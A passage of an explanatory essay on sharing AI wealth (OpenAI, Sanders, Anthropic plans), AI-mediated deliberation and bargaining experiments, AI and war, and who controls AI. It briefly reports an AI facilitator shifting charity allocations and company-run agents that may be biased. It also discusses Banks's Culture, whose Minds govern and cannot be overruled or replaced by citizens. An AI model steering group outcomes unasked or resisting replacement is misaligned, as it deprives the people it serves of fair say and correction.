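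Altman had already pitched donated shares to the Trump administration in 2025, and Trump confirmed the talks in June 2026, Asianet Newsable reported. The version that emerged in July would have every leading American developer put 5 per cent of its shares into a common fund modelled on Alaska's, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth a little over $40 billion. Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would join, according to Tom's Hardware. *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, supported a national fund, while the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, a new kind of investment account for children.

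Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont asked for ten times as much. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June as S. 4825, would impose a one-time tax on AI companies of 50 per cent of their equity, paid in shares. It would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. A seven-member commission would hold the shares and vote with them. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and no more than four could belong to one party, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Companies would have 90 days to separate their AI business from their other business, which would be hard for Google because its search engine now relies heavily on AI.

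Anthropic (2026) ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. While unemployment is around 5 per cent, it wants to start giving Americans investment accounts, funded partly with shares in AI companies. Children already have such accounts, and young adults and workers in jobs exposed to AI would come next. At around 10 per cent, it would extend unemployment benefits and support rules to slow job losses, provided they applied to every company. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, the options would include a universal basic income and an AI wealth fund, but Anthropic says it isn't ready to recommend either. The summary of Sanders's bill credits Anthropic with proposing such funds, but the post it cites, Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), collects other people's ideas and says they aren't necessarily the company's positions.

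Waiting for mass unemployment before creating a public wealth fund would be risky, because people agree to share more easily before they know who will gain. The founders of the kibbutzim agreed to share before they knew this.

Musk's universal high income is the least detailed of the plans. He called federal cheques "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI" but did not say in that remark who would pay for them.

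| Plan | Source of the money | Who benefits | Who controls the shares | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fund | Left open | US citizens | Left open | Ideas for discussion |
| White House talks | 5% of shares, donated | US public, through a fund or children's accounts | Undecided | No details public as of July |
| Sanders's bill | 50% of shares, taken as a tax | US public, through cash and services | Seven-member commission | Introduced, not passed |
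| Anthropic's accounts | Partly AI companies' shares | Eventually all Americans | Left open | Policy proposal |
| Musk's high income | Not stated | People who receive federal cheques | No shares involved | No detailed plan |

### What each person would get

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates that his proposed AI fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay an annual dividend of 5 per cent (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). That comes to $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million US residents. Nobody would be guaranteed that much in cash, because the Treasury could also spend the money on services such as health care and housing. An extra $4,100 would help a family of four, but $1,030 would replace less than 2 per cent of the pay from a lost $60,000 job.

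The plan for a 5 per cent stake would pay much less. Assuming the same 5 per cent return, OpenAI's contribution would give each resident about $6 a year. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5 per cent of its shares, each resident would get about $103 a year.

A universal high income would cost far more. The next table shows the cost of various payments to every resident, compared with current US output of about $31 trillion a year.

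| Yearly payment per person | Total cost a year | Share of US output | Fund needed at a 5% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $103 | $35 billion | 0.1% | $0.7 trillion |
| $1,030 | $350 billion | 1.1% | $7 trillion |
| $12,000 | $4.1 trillion | 13% | $82 trillion |
| $50,000 | $17 trillion | 55% | $340 trillion |

A fund of $340 trillion would be worth 11 years of American output, and roughly twice everything American households now own. Sanders's fund would have to become about 49 times as large to reach that size. This would take 88 years if the fund grew by 4.5 per cent a year after paying its dividend, or 11 years if it doubled every two years, as it might in the automated economy that Binder describes.

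Rapid growth would also make the payments easier to afford. If the economy were ten times as large, $17 trillion would be 5.5 per cent of output, close to the share the United States now spends on Social Security, its public pension system. A universal high income that is unaffordable today could therefore become quite cheap after an industrial explosion. The transition would be difficult if many people lost their jobs before output had grown much.

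### Would falling prices make a small payment enough?

If machines made nearly everything cheap, $1,030 would go further, but it could still cover only a small share of living costs. Someone who needs $30,000 a year might spend $12,000 on goods, $8,000 on health care and other services, and $10,000 on rent. If machines cut the price of goods by 90 per cent and the price of services by half, but rent stayed the same, this person's living costs would fall by almost half, to $15,200. The $1,030 would cover only 7 per cent of that, or less than six weeks' rent.

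Every price, including rent, would have to fall by nearly 97 per cent for $1,030 to buy what $30,000 buys now, but rent could easily rise. Falling prices would add more to what a large payment can buy than to what a small one can. A fund would need about $103 trillion to pay everybody $15,200 a year, about half of what it would need to pay everybody $30,000.

Cheap goods and large dividends also conflict to some extent. If AI companies compete so hard that they sell their services at close to cost, customers gain a lot but shareholders, including a public fund, gain little. If a few companies can charge high prices, the fund earns a lot but citizens pay more. A fund that also owned shares in companies that use AI, as OpenAI suggests, would depend less on the profits of AI companies.

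### Why shares and not taxes?

A government can take part of a company's profits without owning shares in it. The US taxes company profits at 21 per cent, so a profit of $100 leaves $79 for the shareholders. A 5 per cent stake would entitle the public to just under $4 of that. Raising the tax rate to 25 per cent would bring in about the same amount, and every profitable company would pay it. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, responded to the OpenAI talks with "JUST. TAX. THEM." Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a publicity stunt.

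Several Democrats also prefer taxes. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Greg Casar have called for new taxes on AI, Common Dreams reported. Senator Mark Kelly wants large AI companies to pay into an "AI Horizon Fund" for apprenticeships, help for displaced workers, and energy and water systems, according to Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI*.

Shares do have some advantages. They can gain value while a company is still losing money, as OpenAI and Anthropic were when Sanders introduced his bill. A shareholder also owns part of the company's worldwide profit, even if the company reports most of that profit in Ireland.

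But a company that makes no profit is unlikely to pay dividends, so a fund that needed cash would have to sell some of its shares. An article from LPE Project, a group that studies law and political economy, suggests that Sanders's fund could do this regularly and keep its influence because its stake would be large. It couldn't do both for ever, because selling 5 per cent of its remaining shares every year would reduce its stake from 50 per cent to 25 per cent in less than 14 years.

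Altman told Sanders in June that the public should own part of the AI companies but that he couldn't support a 50 per cent stake. Gardels describes Altman's earlier idea of taxing companies above a certain size at 2.5 per cent of their market value a year, payable in shares. If the fund kept all those shares, it would own half of each company after about 27 years, which would at least give investors time to adjust.

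### How the Sanders tax would work

A company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the fund rather than hand over 50 existing ones, as the free-market think tank American Action Forum explains in *An End to AI Competition?*, its critique of the bill. The company would lose no cash, but each existing shareholder's stake would be halved.

Many of those owners are ordinary savers. Large technology companies active in AI make up more than 40 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of big American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the tax took half of these companies, a pension saver with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index would lose about $20,000. The actual loss would be smaller because only the companies' AI businesses would count. Each resident's share of a $7 trillion fund would be worth about $20,600, so most Americans would still gain more than they lost.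 The richest 1 per cent, who own more than half of the publicly traded shares held by households, would pay most of the cost.

The tax would not be strictly one-time, because if a company later issued more shares, even to pay its staff, half of the new shares would go to the fund, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026).

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after paying the tax, with the fund and private investors each owning $50 billion of it. The company then raises $10 billion from new investors for a data centre that adds $10 billion to its value. The fund gets as many new shares as the new investors do, so it keeps its half of the company, which is now worth $55 billion. The new investors own $10 billion, which leaves the earlier private owners with $45 billion. Those owners have lost $5 billion on a sound investment, and would break even only if the data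 centre were worth twice what it cost.

This matters because AI companies need huge amounts of new capital. They could borrow it or use their profits, but young companies often can't do either. A company approaching $200 million in sales would also have a strong reason to stop growing, since its owners would lose half of the business if it crossed that line. A lower tax that rose gradually with size would avoid most of these problems, but it would raise less money.

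### The legal obstacles

The Congressional Research Service warned in August that companies or their shareholders might challenge the Sanders tax as unconstitutional. Under the US Constitution, the government must compensate owners when it takes private property and must divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. Sanders's bill calls the levy an excise tax on a business activity, which could avoid both rules if the courts accepted the label. The courts might reject it because the company would pay the tax by handing over half of its ownership.

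Norway and Alaska had no such problem, because they built their funds on oil that the state already owned or controlled. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute drawing this contrast. Sanders answers that AI companies built their models on the "collective knowledge of humanity", so the public has a claim on them too. That is a reasonable moral argument, since companies that train models on millions of people's writing owe those people something. But it doesn't show that the right share is 50 per cent, and a court would probably want a more specific legal claim.

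Donated shares would be safer from legal challenge because the owners would give them up voluntarily. Axios reported that the donations would probably still need an act of Congress. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that no legal mechanism for giving the public a stake existed as of June.

### The state as owner and regulator

In the summer of 2026 the US government was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models. If the government had owned part of OpenAI, its decision would have affected the value of its own shares. DeHaven adds that the government also buys from, taxes, investigates and can prosecute AI companies, and thinks a part-owner couldn't do these jobs neutrally.

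A larger stake makes the conflict more serious. If delaying a dangerous model cut the value of AI shares by 10 per cent, the dividend from Sanders's fund would fall by about $103 a person, and a president might not want that just before an election. With a 5 per cent stake, the dividend would fall by about $10 a person. Critics of the smaller plan also worry that a government with shares in OpenAI would be more likely to bail it out, according to The Decoder. Sanders's bill bars the fund from bailing out AI companies, but Congress could still use other money to do so.

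Sanders wants the voting rights to give the public the power to slow AI down. The fund's representatives on each company's board would have to pursue goals such as public safety and workers' welfare, even at the expense of profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it. This could make the companies more careful, but it could also make their shares worth less, so the $7 trillion estimate may be too high.

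American Action Forum objects that the same owner would have directors in every large AI company, which could weaken competition. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate the companies' competitive behaviour, but directors with identical instructions might well vote alike. The political risk is greater. No group of private shareholders could outvote the commission at any of these companies, so a president who filled it with loyalists would gain enormous influence over all of them. The rules on nominations and party membership make this harder, but only if Congress and the courts are willing to enforce them.

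Individual accounts would spread ownership much more widely. They would also be harder to cut than Alaska's dividend, because the government would have to take property from named people. But accounts can run out. Anthropic would let people withdraw money for retraining or moving house, and someone without wages might soon spend the rest on food. Trammell and Patel suggest that a society living on capital might need to limit how fast people can spend it, so that they and their children don't end up with nothing. Accounts also grow slowly. At 7 per cent a year, $1,000 takes 34 years to become $10,000.

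### When AI shares fall

People who came to rely on the dividend could lose income if share prices fell, although Sanders told reporters that the public couldn't lose money on the shares because it would get them for nothing. Shares in chip companies lost a quarter of their value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. If Sanders's whole fund had fallen as far, the $1,030 payment would have dropped to about $770.

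Basing the payment on the fund's average value over five years, much as Alaska does with its fund's income, would soften such a fall. A fund that owned many kinds of assets would also be steadier than one that held only AI companies. But AI shares would be better insurance against automation, because they would probably rise sharply if AI replaced most workers, when people would need the money. If AI fell short of expectations, the shares would do badly, but most people would keep their jobs. The insurance would fail if AI destroyed jobs but competition kept the companies' profits low.

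A profitable fund doesn't necessarily help the people who lose their jobs. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, notes that the Trump administration had made 30 investment deals in strategic industries since January 2025, worth $27 billion. The government receives the income, but its use isn't specified. The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel had risen in value by nearly 400 per cent by July, but nobody received a dividend from it.

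### Capital that can leave

Any government that taxes AI heavily risks losing new data centres to other places. Trammell and Patel think this risk is probably the main reason governments already tax capital income less than wages. They expect full automation to make the problem worse. A factory run by robots doesn't need an educated workforce nearby, so its owners could build it almost anywhere, perhaps even at sea or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

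Sanders's bill tries to stop companies from avoiding the tax by moving abroad. A company that moved would still owe the tax if people in the United States still managed and controlled it, or if most of its shareholders stayed the same. OpenAI, for example, would still owe it after moving to Dubai on paper. But the bill wouldn't stop investors from putting their next $10 billion into a new company based in Dubai from the start.

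Governments could instead tax AI where people use it. David Gamage, a tax expert whose ideas Anthropic's 2025 post describes, would tax multinationals according to where their customers live. A company that moved its headquarters would still owe tax on its sales in Texas. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have proposed studying a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process and companies charge for. They think it could work while people are the main customers. If AI systems became the main consumers, by running factories that supplied other factories, governments might have to tax the computers, which owners can put wherever taxes are lowest.

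Land can't move, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. But a tax on land and natural resources can't raise more than the income they generate, which Trammell and Patel put at about 5 per cent of the world's income. If the share is similar in the United States, taxing all of that income would raise about $4,600 a person, which is more than four times Sanders's dividend but not enough to live on. If the economy were ten times larger and the share stayed the same, the tax would raise about $46,000 a person.

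In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to limit tax competition by taxing the profits of large multinationals at 15 per cent or more, which shows that such deals are possible. But in January 2026 they exempted American companies from most of the rules after pressure from Washington. Trammell and Patel hope that AI could help countries monitor one another and make promises they can't easily break, though they call this hope tenuous.

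### People in other countries

All the detailed plans would pay only Americans. That is hard to justify if AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity, as Sanders argues, because people in Lagos and Jakarta also wrote some of the text AI is trained on. But sharing the $350 billion among the world's 8.3 billion people would give each person only about $42 a year.

The money would do far more good if it went to the world's poorest people. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* put the cost of nearly ending extreme poverty at $304 billion a year, less than the dividend from Sanders's fund. Congress is very unlikely to spend the whole dividend abroad, but even a tenth of it, $35 billion, would cover more than a tenth of that cost.

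Foreigners would also help pay for the fund. The Sanders tax would halve every existing shareholder's stake, and American technology companies are among the largest investments of Norway's oil fund. Norwegians would therefore lose part of their public wealth to the American fund.

Other countries could set up their own funds, but few have AI companies to include in them. In 2026, the United Kingdom launched a £500 million fund, about £7 per resident, to invest in British AI. Taxing domestic AI use would be a better source of income for most governments, but it would raise little in poor countries, where people have less to spend on AI.

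OpenAI's April paper says that the solutions "must ultimately be global", according to The Decoder, and Anthropic says it intends its principles to apply everywhere. Neither company has proposed a payment to people in poor countries. The Windfall Clause was more generous to them, since the companies would have given their money to benefit all of humanity. Poor countries would need such payments even more if machines replaced their cheap labour.

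### After the November elections

In a June survey, about seven in ten Americans said that the government should make AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to Schena. Sanders had no official Senate cosponsors when he introduced the bill that month, and Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and will take control in January. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Sanders will have to reintroduce his bill, because unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January. Overriding a veto would require two-thirds of each house, including many Republicans.

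A smaller stake has better prospects. Trump has said he wants the public to own part of the leading AI companies, Altman has offered shares, and many Democrats want the companies to pay something. They could plausibly agree on a few per cent of each company, paid into a fund or into accounts. The stake might pay each American about $100 a year at first. A later Congress could enlarge the fund if AI began to replace workers on a large scale, or spend the money on something else.

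## Can AI help people govern together? Experiments in mediated agreement

A public fund lasts only as long as voters and governments agree to keep it, and people who all have enough can still disagree about how to live together. Some researchers hope AI can help people reach agreement by finding wording that opponents can accept, designing fair ways to share money, or bargaining on people's behalf. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on whether AI could help make assumption 6 true, that people who have enough choose cooperation over rivalry, but most involved small groups of strangers with little at stake.

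### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements that a divided group might accept. Its name comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people discussing a question under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The process had six steps:

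1. Each member privately wrote a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements from these paragraphs.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts.
4. The system treated the predictions as ballots in a ranked-choice election and showed the group the drafts that did best.
5. The members ranked these drafts themselves, then wrote criticisms of the winner.
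6. The system used the criticisms to write new drafts, and the members ranked those too.

In 75 groups, the researchers picked one member at random to compete with the AI as a mediator. They gave this person some training and promised a bonus for statements the others preferred. The others preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and a professional mediator might have done better. The AI's larger advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds, so a town council could use it every week.

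The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a 3–2 split scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60. The score rose by about 8 points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves it by 40, so the average rise is equivalent to roughly one extra person joining the majority in every five groups. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions didn't converge. But when a human mediator's statement beat the AI's, the group seems to have converged about as much, so mediation in general, rather than the AI, may explain the effect.

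The system's first drafts weighted minority opinions in proportion to the number of people who held them, and its revised drafts gave them somewhat more weight.

The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. After deliberation, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions on Brexit didn't change, so mediation may work least well on the most divisive questions.

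Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that participants never talk to one another. They write alone and rate the AI's output, while the designers choose the topics and remove questions likely to provoke offensive comments. Much of politics is about which questions to ask, and here the designers decided that in advance. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's related objection that Habermas himself did not want people to steer deliberation towards consensus.

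*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay by the machine's designers, replies that common ground can include an agreed list of disagreements. For example, a parliament could benefit from a statement that both sides want more housing but disagree about building on farmland. The designers also acknowledge that the machine may treat people unequally. The model that predicts people's rankings may be less accurate for those who don't write in standard English, and it would then cast the wrong votes for them in its simulated election.

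### Facts, values and vague promises

AI seems to help groups more reliably when a question has a right answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to pick the best of three job candidates. Each member had information the others lacked, so the group had to pool it to identify the best candidate. An AI that didn't know the answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early favourites. With its help, 56.5 per cent of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 32.6 per cent without it.

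Google DeepMind researchers found no such gain when groups had to decide what they valued. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed for five minutes how to divide real donations among charities. An AI facilitator didn't significantly increase agreement, though agreement was already so high that it had little room to rise. Participants still preferred having the AI, often because it made them feel included, even though it didn't make them contribute more equally to the conversation.

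The AI also changed where the money went. One version cut the Global Fund for Women's average share by 5.5 percentage points, although nobody had told it to favour or oppose any charity. This apparently happened because the AI kept repeating unusual proposals, which made them seem more reasonable. An operator could presumably influence the result deliberately, and participants might still think the AI was fair.

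Agreement can also be too vague to act on. Almost everyone can accept that housing should be affordable, but people disagree about where to build it. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, studied a public website where AI agents interview their users and then deliberate for them. Two AI judges gave the site's agreed statements 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a government could act on them. When the researchers told a model to be specific, its statements scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed about whether these specific statements represented the users better than a plain summary did. One judge thought so in 87 per cent of clear cases, and the other in only 26 per cent.

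Talking to an AI may also be a poor substitute for talking to political opponents. *DeliberationBench* (2026) confirmed that deliberative polls, in which citizens study an issue and discuss it together, narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans. It found no evidence that conversations with an AI did the same, though these averaged only ten minutes.

### A sharing rule that players voted for

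In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind used AI to design a rule for dividing money. Groups of four played an online game in which one player often started each round with more coins than the others. Each player decided how many coins to pay into a common pot, the pot grew by 60 per cent, and a rule divided it among the players. Under an equal split, players got back only 0.4 of each coin they paid in, so each did better by leaving contributions to others, even though the group as a whole gained from them.

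Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and pays in 5, while three poor players have 4 each and pay in all of them. The pot of 17 grows to 27.2, and three simple rules would divide it as follows:

| Rule for dividing the pot | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins paid in | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins paid in | 3.9 | 7.8 |

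The researchers trained an AI on simulated players, modelled on how real people had played and voted, to find the rule that would win the most votes. Its rule was closest to the last one in the table, but it gave almost nothing back to players who paid in less than about half their coins. Real players then tried the AI's rule alongside each of the others, and most voted for the AI's.

This shows that an AI can find a popular compromise between equality and reward for effort. But with three poor players and one rich one, a rule can win by pleasing just the poor ones. The rich player also couldn't take the coins and leave, as owners of capital often can when one country taxes them and another doesn't. And the rule rewards contributions, so it offers little guidance for a fully automated economy, where most people would have no useful labour to contribute.

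### Agents that bargain for their owners

Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, wants AI to settle disputes through millions of small deals. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could reach a private agreement if bargaining took little time and money. Bargaining is usually slow and expensive, so governments issue general rules instead. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier suggests that everyone could have an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates in seconds. A delivery truck's agent might find that residents of a street where a child has asthma charge more for entry, then either pay them or take another route.

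Suppose a bar would earn an extra £600 by playing music until 2 a.m. on Saturdays. Of its 20 neighbours, 18 would put up with the noise for £15 each and two, who have babies, would want £60 each, for a total of £390. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the bar can pay them all and still gain £210. If the bar has a right to play, the neighbours would have to offer it £600 to stop, which is more than quiet is worth to them. The music plays either way, but in the second case the neighbours get nothing. Krier accepts that somebody has to decide who starts with the right, and leaves this to courts and democratic politics.

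The outcome also depends on wealth. On a rich street, each neighbour might want £150, and the £3,000 total would be too high for the music to go ahead. People on a poor street might accept £15 because they need the money, not because they mind the noise less. Noise and pollution would then tend to end up in poor areas. Basic abundance would reduce this problem, since nobody would have to sell a night's sleep to buy food, but very rich people could still outbid everyone else for quiet, views and land.

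People also have a reason to exaggerate. If the bar pays each neighbour what they ask for, a neighbour who would accept £15 may ask for £100. Krier suggests that neighbours privately tell a shared program their minimum and all receive the same price. But that price would have to be £60 to satisfy the parents, or £1,200 in total, and a deal that could have benefited everyone would fail. Krier would also charge people who keep naming extreme prices, but that would penalise parents who really can't bear the noise.

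Faster bargaining doesn't remove this difficulty. In 1990 the economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved that when each person has a veto and is the only one who knows their own price, the chance of completing a worthwhile deal can shrink towards zero as the group grows. AI agents would have to prove that they were reporting their owners' real preferences.

Agents also differ in quality. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents traded belongings on behalf of the company's employees. People with the stronger model completed about two more deals on average, and it sold the same item for $2.68 more, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2 per cent more. That is a small amount on one purchase, but people with weaker agents would pay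 it repeatedly. Krier proposes publicly funded basic agents, similar to public defenders. These would help people bargain but wouldn't increase the money or goods they have to trade.

A company that runs the agents could also bias them in its own favour. Krier expects competition to prevent this, because users would abandon an agent that served somebody else, but they would have to notice the bias first. On the Habermolt website, only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion that their agent submitted. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase, although nearly all of the agents had plenty of information about their users. These opinions probably reflected the model's habits more than the users' views. A bias in a popular model could likewise affect millions of negotiations at once.

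Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a June 2026 trial at a temporary village in California, partly inspired by Krier's essay. The institute published Krier's essay and helped run the trial. Residents created 82 AI representatives, which considered 35 proposals and divided $10,000 of community money among them. One owner said their representative "did vote pretty much how I would have", but the owners didn't confirm the final allocation. Elsewhere in the village, agents each trying to help their own user used up the AI credits they all shared, which suggests that loyal agents can overuse a common resource just as people do.

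Some disputes are about sacred values rather than price. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees about hypothetical peace deals that gave up something they held sacred. Adding money to the deal made them angrier and more supportive of violence. A symbolic concession from the other side, such as giving up a sacred claim of its own, reduced both their anger and their support for violence. Krier would settle questions of community values by equal vote instead of by price, which makes sense but brings back the disagreements that politics already has.

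### Automation as a commons

*Anarchist Automation* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proposes relying more on shared ownership and rules than on prices. Despite the title, the plan keeps the democratic state. Communities and cooperatives would run much of the energy supply, manufacturing and food production. Information that costs nothing to copy would be free, and everyone would be entitled to a minimum of scarce goods whether or not they could contribute. Each service would need at least two independent versions, so that dissatisfied users could switch and take their data with them. The same rule would make Krier's market safer too, since people can't easily leave a bad agent that holds years of their history.

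On the noisy street, the residents and the bar would make a rule together and enforce it, perhaps with a warning before a fine. The bar couldn't pay to be exempt, which protects people on a poor street from giving up sleep for money. But a majority who liked the music could outvote the two parents, whom Krier's market would at least have compensated.

Both proposals draw on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who documented communities that had successfully managed shared fisheries and forests. These communities usually had clear membership, a say for the people affected, monitoring, and penalties that started small. The kibbutzim had much the same features. Garrido-Merchán acknowledges that Ostrom's evidence covers particular shared resources and doesn't show how to divide steel or chips across a whole economy. The plan also doesn't explain how communities would get the machines from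 their present owners, and Sanders's much simpler fund had trouble at the same step.

### Do richer countries fight less?

Agreement within a country would help little if its neighbour attacked. Richer countries do seem to have fewer civil wars. In 2003, James Fearon and David Laitin found that when income per person was $1,000 lower, the odds of a civil war starting in a given year were about 41 per cent higher. They thought this was mainly because poor states have weak police and armies, rather than because poor people have more grievances. If they are right, abundance could bring order by strengthening the state, without making people more cooperative.

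The source of the wealth also matters. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas found that during Colombia's civil conflict, violence rose in coffee-growing areas when coffee prices fell, probably because lower pay for farm work made joining an armed group more attractive. In oil-producing areas, violence rose when oil prices rose, because there was more to steal. An automated economy would resemble the oil areas in this respect, because whoever seized the machines could keep most of the output.

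Trade has mixed effects on peace. *Make Trade Not War?* (Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, 2008) found that two countries are less likely to fight if they trade a lot with each other, but more likely to if they trade a lot with everyone else, because each can then do without the other. Robots that let a country make nearly everything itself might further weaken trade's restraint on war. Trade and prosperity also did not prevent the First World War, and Russia already had plenty of land when it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

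Fearon explained in 1995 how countries can end up fighting even when both would prefer a deal. Suppose two countries dispute a province worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 10 in the fighting whoever won, so war is worth 40 to each on average. Both would rather split the province equally and get 50.

Now suppose one country will soon have far better AI and a 90 per cent chance of winning a war. It could then expect 80 from fighting, so it would leave its neighbour at most 20. The neighbour could expect 40 by fighting now and may therefore attack, although both would do better if the stronger country could commit to the equal split. AI could make such shifts in power unusually fast, since a small difference in growth rates matters a great deal when economies double every year.

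Abundance would help if it gave countries more to lose. If each side lost 40 in a war, the neighbour would end up with only 10 by fighting now and might get up to 50 by waiting. But if the value of the province and the losses from war both rose tenfold, the reason to attack would be as strong as before. Governments also compete for status and security, which one country often gains at another's expense. And they have nothing like Star Trek's Vulcans to unite them.

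### What governments agreed in 2026

After a summit with China in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue between the two countries on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The incident channel may be the most useful result so far, because it can work without trust. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, during the Cold War, to reduce the risk of accidental war.

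President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

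Even a written promise of human control would be hard to check. An officer who approves a machine-selected target every few seconds is involved in the decision but may have little control over it. Inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell how an army uses its software.

Meanwhile, on 19 November a new American rule began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The American and Chinese governments each have reason to want limits on AI, but also to want the other to be behind when the limits take effect.

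Britain's Manchester Compact is still a proposal, and no other country has signed it. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would seek the compact when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. In December, Business Quarter reported that Burnham had also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so British companies may have to wait for the G20 to learn what the law will require of them.

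## Who controls the machines: the Culture, AI 2027 and gradual disempowerment

A promise to keep AI under human control leaves open which humans will control it. Assumption 5, that AI systems do what people broadly want, therefore raises three questions. Does the AI do what its makers intend? Whose intentions count? And if the public dislikes the result, can it still correct or replace the AI? A society could get a good answer to one of these and a bad answer to another, as happens in the Culture novels, the AI 2027 forecast and the academic argument about gradual disempowerment, which all describe rich societies that depend on AI.

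### The Culture

The Culture, the setting of Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, is a civilisation of about thirty trillion people, most of whom live on artificial worlds in space. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes a society where nobody has to work and there is hardly anything worth stealing. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run the starships and many of the Orbitals, ring-shaped habitats about three million kilometres across.

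Citizens of the Culture have more personal freedom than anyone on Earth. They live for 350 to 400 years and can change sex over about a year. Anyone can call a vote on any issue, and everyone affected, including machines, has one vote. The Culture has no laws. People who behave badly stop getting invited to parties, and a murderer gets a "slap-drone", a robot that follows them for life to make sure they never kill again. Whole groups can also leave. When ships and habitats voted on whether to fight a war, the minority declared itself neutral, and many of its members never fully rejoined.

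Citizens apparently can't overrule the Minds. The AI that runs an Orbital usually carries out the result of a vote, while humans take turns as liaison officers. If the residents voted to replace that AI and it refused, they would have to hope that other Minds took their side. Passengers on a starship have even less say. Banks writes that even the most arrogant ships pretend to listen when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova. AIs have designed the new AIs for nearly all of the Culture's history, so people don't choose the Minds' values either. Anyone who emigrates loses access to the Culture's technology.

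Banks gives two reasons why this doesn't turn into tyranny. The first is that self-sufficient habitats in space are hard to besiege, so a ruler can't easily hold on to people who want to leave. That is little help on Earth, where a country can't move out of its government's reach. The second is the Minds' character. Their designers make them want to experience and understand things, and Banks thinks such a mind would find it boring to fill the universe with copies of itself.

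*The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, describes the Minds as governing the Culture's worlds, which seems right even though the Culture holds referendums. People live well there because the Minds are kind, and Banks can choose to write them that way.

### AI 2027: a committee in charge

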